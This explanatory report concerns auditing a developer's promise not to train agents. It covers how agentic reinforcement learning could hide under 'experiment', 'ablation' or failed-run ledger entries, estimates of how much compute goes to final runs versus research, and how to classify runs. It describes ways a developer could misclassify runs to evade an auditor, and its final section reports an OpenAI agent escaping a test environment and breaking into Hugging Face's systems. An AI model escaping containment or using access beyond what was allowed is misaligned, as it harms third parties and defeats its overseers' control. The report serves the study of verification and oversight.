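# Undeclared AI training hidden in experimental, ablation and failed-run compute

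## The promise being audited and the terms needed to follow it

Companies that develop large AI models run many computations besides the ones that produce their products. They train small models to compare methods, repeat runs with one thing changed, abandon runs that go wrong, and use older models to write training data for newer ones. This work uses the same kinds of chips as the training of a released model, and outsiders rarely see it. It matters to anyone who wants to check what a developer trains rather than what it releases.

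Suppose a developer has promised to build only tools. Its models may answer questions or do one narrow job, but it will not train general-purpose agents that carry out long tasks on their own. An outside auditor checking the promise receives two documents. One is the declared recipe, the developer's statement of the stages, data, methods and compute (computing power) behind each model. It lists no agentic reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for the outcomes of multi-step actions with tools or in a simulated environment. The other is the run ledger, a list of every job on the developer's chips with its size, duration, stated purpose and outputs. The jobs in the recipe account for part of the ledger, and a large block of the rest is labelled "research". The auditor has to judge whether that block could contain undeclared agentic reinforcement learning.

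### Where the promise comes from

The case is invented, but people have proposed similar restrictions. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants developers to build controllable "Tool AI" instead. He would enforce this with compute caps and strict liability, with lighter liability for weak, narrow or passive systems. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a research plan rather than a ban, aimed at building "Scientist AI", a question-answering system with no goals of its own. No law appears to impose a tool-only restriction today. Aguirre criticizes the EU's AI Act for not restricting development of the most dangerous systems. The closest American proposal, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial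 Superintelligence Act* (September 2026), defines the forbidden systems by what they can do, regardless of training method. Both the House and Senate versions are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Neither of the 2025 proposals forbids agentic reinforcement learning as such. Aguirre counts competent but narrow and controllable agents as Tool AI, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a narrow agent, such as one that drives a car, might be safe enough to operate. But Bengio and colleagues are much stricter than the promise in another respect. They say that agency depends on intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and that ordinary tuning on instructions and human feedback already gives a language model some goal-directedness. Even a model without that tuning can work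 as an agent if the surrounding software, known as scaffolding, puts a goal in the prompt and carries out the actions the model writes down.

So a developer could keep the promise exactly and still end up with something agent-like. The promise's advantage is that it concerns an activity that either happened on the chips or did not. Aguirre's test for a "passive" system instead concerns the finished model, which must be very limited in its ability to perform complex multi-step tasks without human control, even after modest modification. An auditor would have to try the modifications to establish this.

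### Training a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's outputs on some score. The first stage for a language model is pretraining, in which the score measures how well the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into something people can use. They usually include training on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning.

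In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task. A program, a person or another model scores each one, and the training software adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Each scored attempt, called a rollout, may be one line of arithmetic or several hours of work in a simulated office, and a training run may need a great many rollouts.

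During any of these stages, the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers use checkpoints to resume after a crash or to start several new runs from one point. Each checkpoint is itself a model that someone can load and run, so an abandoned run may still produce something useful. A model's lineage is the record of the checkpoints, data and teacher models that went into it. A teacher model is one whose outputs are used to train another model.

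These records use two units of compute. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, very roughly, with a cluster of about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which puts one chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and one GPU-hour at about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The Standard reports that the House bill would treat a system as "advanced" starting at 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. At full speed, that much compute takes about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or 1,000 chips for 116 days. Real jobs run well below full speed, and at an average of 40 per cent the same training takes 290 days.

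The conversion matters because ledgers normally record GPU-hours, while legal thresholds tend to be in FLOP. A reinforcement learning job can use many GPU-hours but relatively few FLOP. The model generates text one fragment at a time, which tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and the chip may do nothing at all while a rollout waits for an outside program to finish.

### One model, two kinds of practice

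A developer can use a bug in a small piece of calendar software in two ways to train a language model that has finished pretraining.

In the first, the prompt contains the faulty function and a question about why it returns the wrong date in leap years. The model writes a paragraph in response, and a grading program compares that paragraph with a reference answer, scoring it 1 if it names the right cause and 0 otherwise. This is reinforcement learning, but it trains the model to answer a question.

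In the second, the model gets a terminal on an isolated computer that holds the whole project, and an instruction to make the failing tests pass. It writes a command to list the files, and the output is added to its context. It opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, gets an error, and edits again. The rollout ends after perhaps forty such steps, and the grading program gives it 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This is agentic reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on the outcome of a chain of actions.

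The mathematics of the update can be the same for question answering and agentic tasks. In one simple version, the software generates a group of rollouts for the same task and computes an advantage Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄ for each rollout i, where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the group's average reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, two successes in eight rollouts give an average of 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The software then moves the weights in the direction of the sum of Aᵢ ∇ log p(rollout i), where p is the probability that the model assigned to the text it generated. This makes the successful rollouts more likely and the others less likely. The +0.75 applies to a paragraph in the question-answering case but to all forty commands in the agentic case, including the useless ones, so it takes many rollouts to distinguish the useful commands from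 the useless ones.

Both jobs might start from the same checkpoint, run on the same chips and share most of their code. The ledger entry "RL on coding tasks" would be true of either. They differ in the environment around the model, the length of the rollouts and what the reward measures, but a one-line description can omit all three. Some cases fall in between, such as a model that may call a calculator once before it answers. A workable promise would have to specify how many steps, and which tools, make a task agentic.

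### Final runs and research compute

A final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that produces a released model's weights, including post-training. The rest of the developer's research and development compute is research compute, which is usually the larger share. An experiment is a run done to learn something about a method, though the line between experiments and training runs is disputed. An ablation is an experiment in which the developer removes or changes one component of a training method to measure its effect. A failed run is one that the developer abandons or judges unusable because of a fault, a bad setting or a poor result.

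The ledger below is invented. It covers a developer with 1,000 research and development chips over 100 days, or 2.4 million GPU-hours.

| Ledger entry | What the job did | Term | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring model | Pretrained and post-trained the model that the company then released | Final training run | 700,000 |
| Data-mix trials | Trained thirty small models on different proportions of code, books and web pages | Experiments | 500,000 |
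| Coding-reward ablations | Repeated a short reinforcement learning run with and without partial credit for incomplete answers | Ablations | 400,000 |
| Large model, first attempt | Stopped after a software fault fed the model the same documents repeatedly | Failed run | 200,000 |
| Worked solutions | Had an older model write mathematics exercises for later training | Data generation | 300,000 |
| Prototype | Trained a model that the company decided not to release | Unreleased model | 200,000 |
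| Idle and repair | None | None | 100,000 |

These terms depend on different kinds of fact. Whether a run is final depends on what later happened to its weights, and someone with access to the released model and the run's last checkpoint can in principle compare them. Whether a run is an experiment depends on its purpose, and the only evidence of purpose in the ledger is the developer's own statement. Whether a run failed is the team's judgement, often a matter of degree, and a disappointing model may still work.

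Aguirre's proposed standard for counting compute shows how such runs can be missed. He would count towards a model every computation that could have affected its output, including the preparation of its data and the training of any larger model used to teach it. The worked solutions in the table would therefore count towards whichever model later learned from them. But if a developer trains several models and discards many of the trials on human judgement, the discarded trials do not count towards the model it keeps. This is sensible for measuring how much compute shaped a given model, since discarded weights have no influence on the retained ones. It is awkward for an audit of what the developer trained, because the coding-reward ablations and the failed run would be in no released model's total, and a recipe written model by model would not need to describe them.

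### Missing runs and misclassified runs

An auditor checking the records can miss a forbidden run either because it is absent from the ledger or because it is listed there under a false or outdated purpose. This report is about the second case, called a misclassified run.

An auditor can detect a missing run largely by counting chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a form of compute accounting in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets a verifier check that the registry is correct, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the developer in the invented ledger deleted the line for 400,000 GPU-hours. The remaining entries would add up to 2 million, but the chips could have supplied 2.4 million, and the auditor would ask about the difference. To avoid the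 question, the developer would have to disguise the time as other work or use chips the auditor did not know about. Scher and Thiergart treat locating chips as a separate task, and prefer tracking them through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres.

Now suppose that the line stays in the ledger, but the 400,000 GPU-hours of "coding-reward ablations" were in fact one long agentic run with a terminal and a test suite. Every total is still correct and no chip-hours are left over, so the counting argument works only if someone also checks that each entry is described accurately. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier might re-run part of a declared job, or try to classify jobs from outside measurements such as power consumption, though they expect classification to be difficult when the other side is trying to deceive. Their worked case is also easier than this one in one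 important respect, because they ask whether known chips are carrying out a training run above an agreed size, whereas the auditor of a tool-only promise has to recognise a kind of training at any size. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both the classification and the verification of compute workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

A run can become misclassified without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a researcher launches a two-day test of a new coding environment and accurately records it as an ablation. The results look promising, so a colleague extends the job for a week and then for a month, but nobody updates the purpose field. The company has now trained an agent under a description that was accurate only at the start. Deliberate concealment could leave exactly the same entry, so an auditor cannot tell from the ledger alone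 whether the misclassification was deliberate, or even that the run was misclassified.

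## How much compute goes to final training runs and how much to research

The released model in the invented ledger took 700,000 of 2.4 million GPU-hours, or 29 per cent. Researchers have estimated the equivalent share for three real companies, measured in money instead of GPU-hours, at between about 10 and 23 per cent. They had to work from leaked accounts, stock exchange filings and assumptions about chip prices, so these percentages are approximate.

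### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and companies, made the first of these estimates in 2025. It started from OpenAI's compute bill. The Information and The New York Times had reported, from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, that the company was spending $3 billion that year on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion on research compute, which it amortised over several years.

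Amortising a cost spreads it over more than one year of accounts, so the $1 billion is probably only part of what OpenAI paid for research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed two yearly instalments, so it doubled the figure to $2 billion and added the $3 billion for training, giving a total of $5 billion for research and development compute. It combined the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

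The two-year assumption has a modest effect. The estimated share for final runs would fall from 9.6 per cent to 8 per cent with three instalments, which would make the total $6 billion, and rise to 12 per cent with no amortisation, which would make it $4 billion. Doubling the $1 billion may also overstate the total somewhat, since part of that sum could be a second instalment on compute that OpenAI used in 2023.

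Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final runs. OpenAI owned little AI hardware in 2024, so Epoch AI priced everything at cloud rental rates. It counted the models that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training a model and announcing it.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the roughly $480 million total for final runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster that trained it, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, than about its FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives about 63,000 chips for 122 days, or 185 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $390 million at $2.12 an hour.

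For the other models, Epoch AI worked from estimates of training compute, some of which have very wide ranges. It estimated between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, but between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ for the video generator Sora Turbo. For the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, it estimated between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the models they started from, presumably GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

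GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, or 24 per cent of the $5 billion, at the top of all three of its ranges, and $130 million, or less than 3 per cent, at the bottom. Both are unlikely because each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and all three values would have to be extreme together. The spending total is also uncertain because the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its heavy losses, which are consistent with a total compute bill of around $6 billion.

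OpenAI's own categories may matter more to an auditor than the headline percentage. The company classed $3 billion as training, but if Epoch AI is roughly right, only $480 million of that, or 16 per cent, went into the final runs of its released models. An auditor who finds "training" in a set of accounts therefore cannot assume that the spending produced a released model.

### MiniMax, Z.ai and the conversion from FLOP to dollars

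Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, provide a firmer starting point. Both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, which makes the final runs easier to estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the same organisation, combines the spending disclosures with information about the published models.

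Denain and Wu first matched each spending period with the models released in a period that starts and ends one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's compute some months before releasing it. They matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases in calendar year 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

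They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The term in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour of real work. For the peak, they used 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the rating of Nvidia's H800 chip. They used a higher figure for MiniMax-M2, the only model whose developer trained it in a faster, less precise number format. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak a job achieves. They assumed 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and for training on example answers, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

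At 25 per cent utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The same run costs $5.6 million at 15 per cent utilisation and $3 per GPU-hour, and $1.2 million at 35 per cent and $1.50.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these is right, so Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 50,000 random combinations to see how widely the results varied. In each draw they applied one price and one level of utilisation to every model, because they thought both depend mainly on the market and the period. This was the cautious choice, since with separate values for each model, high and low guesses would have partly cancelled out and made the totals look more certain than they are. They give two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and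 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning more expensive and so raise the share attributed to final runs that use a lot of it.

The results were 22.6 per cent for MiniMax (about $32 million of $141 million) and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai (about $27 million of $216 million).

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the estimated cost of training the video generator Hailuo 02, because the company disclosed too little about how it trained the model. Denain and Wu's median estimate is $18 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $5 million to $51 million. They consider the median reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7 per cent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn them the most. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the share for final runs to 12.2 per cent, with an interval from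 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That is a lower bound, since the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. With MiniMax's other models held at their median cost, the share would be about 16 per cent at the low end of the Hailuo 02 range and 48 per cent at the high end.

Z.ai's $216 million total covers compute that the company bought from others but not hardware that it owned, so the true share for final runs is probably a little below 12.3 per cent. The assumed delay between paying for compute and releasing a model could matter more, because spending grew so fast. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI reports that Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute in the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $33 million for the second half of 2024. If spending ran evenly within each half-year, and spending in the second quarter of 2024 matched spending in the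 third, then moving the spending window back by three months would cut the total to about $140 million and raise the share to 19 per cent.

The same breakdown lists $142 million for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for four quarters. One of the two pages may have the wrong period, or the two may include slightly different costs. Adding another quarter of spending would lower MiniMax's share somewhat.

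All three percentages are shares of spending. Shares of the operations performed could be different, because chips sit idle more often in research than in a final run. If final runs took 10 per cent of the money at 30 per cent utilisation, and research took the rest at 15 per cent, final runs would perform 18 per cent of the operations. Spending is a better guide than operations to a ledger in GPU-hours, because an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one, but it would be a mistake to apply these percentages to a legal threshold in FLOP.

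Denain and Wu also left out any models that the companies trained for particular customers and never released publicly. They doubt this affects the results much, since such models probably needed only a little extra training on top of a public model. In an audit, these models would still be finished, working systems, but this calculation counts their training in the same remainder as the experiments.

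### Older estimates and open models

An earlier estimate of research's share of compute was much lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. The final run therefore takes 25 to 83 per cent of the compute, or 45 per cent at the median. The later estimates are all above that range of multiples, at about 4.4 for MiniMax, 8.1 for Z.ai and 10.4 for OpenAI.

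Cottier and colleagues had only a few data points. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 used 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, which adds 14 per cent to the main run. This is a minimum because it excludes failures and other experiments. For BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters (weights), smaller models took about 63 per cent of the compute. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total at roughly twice the compute of the largest run. A study of Meta's AI infrastructure suggested a 1:2 ratio of experimentation to training, although "training" there included more tuning and retraining. Cottier and colleagues set the upper limit of 4 by judging how many large experiments a developer might plausibly need before the main run.

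This explains part of the difference. The evidence covers models from 2020 to 2022 and Meta's general practice around that time. Cottier and colleagues also applied the multiple to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, but they had no information about how many experiments went into either.

The two methods also measure different things. Cottier and colleagues estimated how much compute went into developing one model, and treated smaller models in the same family as overhead. Denain and Wu started from everything a company spent on research and development, and would count one of those smaller models as a final run if the company released it. A company-wide total also includes basic research, abandoned products and work on models still years away.

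OpenAI's $480 million of final runs would imply about $1.1 billion for developing its released models at a multiple of 2.2, and about $1.9 billion at a multiple of 4. Epoch AI's total is $5 billion. So either each model came to need far more experiments than in the GPT-3 era, or more than $3 billion went into work that belonged to no model released in that period. Both are probably true to some extent. The second is a bigger problem for an auditor, because no declared recipe would cover that work.

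The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its OLMo language models in full, has recorded the resources used in development more carefully than most companies. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) compares figures from two papers on these models. The first, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison and colleagues, 2025), attributed two thirds of the project's environmental impact to training the released versions. The second, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), covered the latest generation of OLMo and put final runs at 18 per cent of total compute, with some individual training phases as low as 2 per cent.

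One figure is a share of environmental impact and the other a share of compute, but that difference probably explains little of the drop. López-Rauhut and colleagues, citing Morrison's own work, expect the two kinds of share to be close. The same institute's share fell from two thirds to less than a fifth between two papers, so an auditor could not assume that a developer's share for one generation of models would hold for the next.

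The figures for BLOOM show how much the final model's share depends on which work is counted as part of the project. Cottier and colleagues report that the final model used 37 per cent of the project's energy. López-Rauhut and colleagues, citing the same study, put its share of the compute at 31 per cent and note that this covers only work on the cluster that trained the final model.

### Inside one project

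The company estimates group together all compute outside the final runs. Breaking that total down requires examining individual jobs, which López-Rauhut and colleagues did for Moshi, a model for real-time spoken conversation that the French laboratory Kyutai built over nine months. Kyutai shared detailed logs of 3,534 training runs and overall totals for Helium, the text-only language model from which Moshi's main network started. The whole project used 3.26 million GPU-hours, or 372 GPU-years.

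Training the final models took less than 4 per cent of this. Design and tuning took 71 per cent, ablations and safety analyses 11 per cent, and debugging and failed runs almost 14 per cent. Failed runs alone accounted for about 10 per cent.

These categories are narrower than their names suggest. López-Rauhut and colleagues counted a run as failed if it performed so badly that nobody could use it even to choose better settings. A run that worked but explored an idea Kyutai later dropped was counted as design and tuning. A looser definition of failure, such as any run that did not lead to the product, could move a good part of the 71 per cent into the failed category.

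Unexpectedly, Kyutai ran most of the ablations after it had finished the final model, to justify its design choices in a scientific paper. They used about three times as much compute as the final training, mainly because some of them repeated compute-heavy pretraining. An auditor reading Kyutai's ledger would therefore have seen large pretraining jobs start after the model was complete, although the reason for them was ordinary.

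The final run's share of compute varied widely across Moshi's four parts. For Helium, a fairly standard language model, the final run took 15.5 per cent of the compute that Kyutai spent on that part. For the main speech network, the share was 3.9 per cent in pretraining, 0.9 per cent in post-training and 2.0 per cent in fine-tuning, the last stage, in which the network learned to behave as an assistant. For the component that turns sound into units the network can process, it was 0.9 per cent. The fourth part, which generates synthetic conversations, was a variant of the main network, and Kyutai had already done most of the design work for it. The shares for its two stages were 10.6 and 8.2 per cent.

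Final runs took the smallest share of compute where Kyutai was doing something new. Developers of text models can use scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting a large model's performance from small ones, to do much of their testing with little compute. Developers of this kind of speech model had no established practice of doing this, so Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at full scale. López-Rauhut and colleagues also note that Kyutai was a new laboratory that built Moshi from scratch, while established laboratories build on earlier projects whose compute is not counted toward the latest model.

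The sizes of individual runs are known only for the parts other than Helium. In those parts, the 13 per cent of runs that took more than about one GPU-month used 89 per cent of the compute. One GPU-month is 730 GPU-hours, which a server with eight chips can complete in less than four days. The 19 largest runs, at more than three GPU-years each, used 30 per cent of the compute. Another 42 per cent of the runs took less than one GPU-day each and added very little to the total.

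Kyutai's failed runs and ablations used similar amounts of compute in total, but the failed runs were more numerous and usually much smaller. The 1,472 failed runs, 42 per cent of the total, averaged roughly nine GPU-days each. Only four exceeded one GPU-year, because people usually noticed the problem and cancelled the job. The 80 ablation runs averaged about half a GPU-year each, and thirteen exceeded one GPU-year. At a laboratory like this one, a very large failed run would therefore be rare enough to ask about, unlike a very large ablation.

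No fine-tuning run used more than one GPU-month, and all the fine-tuning of the main network took less than 1 per cent of the project's compute. Yet fine-tuning had a large effect on how the finished model behaves, so the compute recorded in a ledger entry is a poor guide to how much the job changed the model.

Moshi is less informative about the promise not to train agents, because none of the training phases that López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish is reinforcement learning. Their figures therefore do not show how large a reinforcement learning experiment or ablation tends to be.

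Their study was also much easier to carry out than a hostile audit would be. Kyutai wanted it to succeed, and Alexandre Défossez, one of Moshi's creators, extracted the data and answered questions about how to interpret it. Even so, López-Rauhut and colleagues had no detailed data about the additional machines Kyutai had rented at an unspecified location for three months, and they had only the totals for Helium.

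### Frontier developers in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would soon provide better data. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on 26 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers. After deducting the cost of free access to Claude, the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent of the total, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

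This sum is the denominator for an estimate like Denain and Wu's, but it includes the cost of Anthropic's staff using Claude for all sorts of work as well as the cost of training models. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic shares its compute across all purposes and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Outsiders therefore cannot check the allocation behind even the 66 per cent figure.

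The figures for 2025 are broken down no further. Epoch AI, using a report by The Information, put Anthropic's research and development compute for that year at $4.1 billion and its inference at $2.7 billion, a total of $6.8 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes The Wall Street Journal's later figure of $7.3 billion for the whole year, taken from the draft prospectus. The two totals are fairly close, which is mildly reassuring about Epoch AI's use of similar press reports for OpenAI.

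According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, with more going to research and development in 2024. For the division within research and development, the page only refers back to the 2024 estimate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until next year, so its prospectus will take longer.

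None of these figures for 2025 and 2026 separates final training runs from research. Repeating Epoch AI's calculation for Anthropic with the new spending totals would also require the training compute of each Claude model, which Anthropic does not publish. The spending totals are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists almost $10 billion of compute and infrastructure spending by Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

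### How far the figures can be generalised

| Developer or project | Period or publication | Share of final runs | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% of $5 billion | Spending | Epoch AI |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% of $141 million | Spending | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% of $216 million | Spending | Denain and Wu |
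| Single large models | Published 2024 | 25 to 83%, median 45% | Compute for one model | Cottier and colleagues |
| BLOOM | Published 2023 | 31% | Compute on one cluster | López-Rauhut and colleagues |
| OLMo | Published 2025 | About 67% | Environmental impact | López-Rauhut and colleagues |
| OLMo, latest generation | Published 2026 | 18% | Compute | López-Rauhut and colleagues |
| Moshi | Published 2026 | Under 4% of 3.26 million GPU-hours | GPU-hours | López-Rauhut and colleagues |

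Final runs probably took well under half of the spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, which differ greatly in size, country and business model. The three estimates are not independent, though. One organisation produced them all, using similar methods and the same range of chip prices, so a mistake in the method could affect all three. The companies were also not chosen to be representative. Two were about to list on a stock exchange, and journalists had seen the third one's figures.

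These figures do not support a typical value such as 10 per cent, because large final runs are infrequent and a year's share depends on whether one falls within it. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 a few months later, outside Epoch AI's window, its share for 2024 would have been about 2 per cent on the same spending.

Denain and Wu considered whether a company's distance from the frontier explains the differences. A follower can learn from the leaders' publications or train on the output of their models, and so should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, since it spends the highest share of compute on final training runs of the three companies, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard the question as open because the data cover only three companies and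 have wide margins of error.

Moshi is weak evidence for a general claim about percentages, and López-Rauhut and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other projects. It was a new kind of model from a new laboratory, and the entire project used less than a fiftieth of the GPU-hours that Epoch AI's central assumptions imply for the final run of GPT-4.5. It does show what kinds of job use the compute outside final training runs, and that most of the compute can go to ordinary design work that never reaches a released model.

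An auditor of the tool-only promise can therefore expect to see a large share of research in the ledger. If an auditor had checked every final run at OpenAI in 2024 and found them all as declared, about 90 per cent of the spending would still have been unexamined. The size of the research share is also a poor indicator of undeclared training. A rule that flagged any developer with more than 80 per cent of its compute in research would have flagged OpenAI, Z.ai, Kyutai and the latest OLMo project, and passed MiniMax, whether or not any of them had trained an agent.

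## What separates an experiment from a training run

An auditor checking the research part of a ledger has to decide when the label "experiment" is accurate, and there is no agreed definition. Companies, regulators and researchers variously use the developer's purpose, the size of the run, the training method, or what happens to the weights. These tests give the same result for most jobs. The data-mix trials in the invented ledger, for example, are experiments under every test, provided the team deletes the small models afterwards. They give different results when a job's role changes after it starts, or when researchers have to use a training method to study it.

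### Four runs that are hard to classify

Suppose one of the coding-reward ablations in the same ledger produces a checkpoint better than the company's current model, so the team builds the next product on it.

Engineers also resume the first attempt at the large model. They fix the software fault that made them stop and continue from a checkpoint saved before it occurred.

The prototype the company decided not to release turns out to explain mathematics well. The company has it write a large set of worked answers and trains a released model on them.

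Two researchers want to know whether longer rollouts make reinforcement learning unstable. To find out, they have to train models on forty-step tasks in a terminal, which they do a dozen times. They write up the results and delete the models.

| Run | Purpose | Size | Method | What becomes of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation whose checkpoint the team keeps | Experiment at first, training run later | Probably an experiment | Agent training if the tasks had many steps | Training run |
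| Failed run that engineers resume | Training run throughout | Training run | Pretraining, so not agent training | Training run |
| Discarded model that teaches a released one | Intended product at first, teacher later | Training run | Depends on how the company trained the teacher | Disputed |
| Study of reinforcement learning | Experiment | Probably an experiment | Agent training | Experiment, if the researchers really delete them |

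### Purpose

Purpose works well as a test for the failed run. The company was trying to build a product, and the software fault did not turn the attempt into research, even if the company later records it as research in its ledger.

The ablation is harder to classify because its purpose changed while the computation stayed the same, and the ledger may still list the old purpose. The reinforcement learning study is for research throughout, but it trains agents. If the tool-only promise exempted research, the developer could train as many agents as it liked for research purposes.

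In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise regulators against a similar exemption, which would leave safety-oriented training out of a model's compute total. They note that it is often hard to tell whether a technique improves safety or capability, and that some techniques improve both.

The EU's AI Act nevertheless gives purpose some legal weight. Article 3(63) excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The ablation's checkpoint and the resumed model would therefore lose their exemption on release, while the models in the reinforcement learning study would keep theirs. On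 the plain wording, a very capable agent that a company trained and kept for its own research would also stay exempt.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects a developer to estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the total will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. There is nothing to release at that point, so the duty has to depend on what the developer intends to do with the model.

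The Commission's guidelines also say that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and note that smaller experimental runs may come before it. Everything the same company does with the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle. An agentic experiment that began from a product's pretrained weights would arguably be part of that product's lifecycle, whatever the researchers' purpose. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how to read the Act.

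### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI publicly distinguished runs by their purpose in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. In July, one of OpenAI's agents had escaped from the environment of a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety rules.

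OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold on the day of the announcement. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued so that OpenAI could study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards before starting the large run. Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

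Separately, OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security reports that by 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the new standards, but OpenAI still had to move a significant number of jobs to more secure environments. After the break-in, OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later assessed these jobs individually before letting them resume.

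OpenAI therefore used several of the tests at once. The two-week pause depended on purpose and method, and the longer hold depended on size. The new monitoring rules depended on method and capability. They covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, whether or not the company planned to release the result.

It was reasonable to define a temporary slowdown by the purpose of the runs, because a pause on all reinforcement learning would have stopped the small runs that OpenAI needed to decide whether the large one was safe. The same wording would work poorly in a tool-only promise, because the two researchers could have continued their study throughout the two weeks, and so could a team whose ablation later became a product. None of the reports suggests that OpenAI used the pause in this way.

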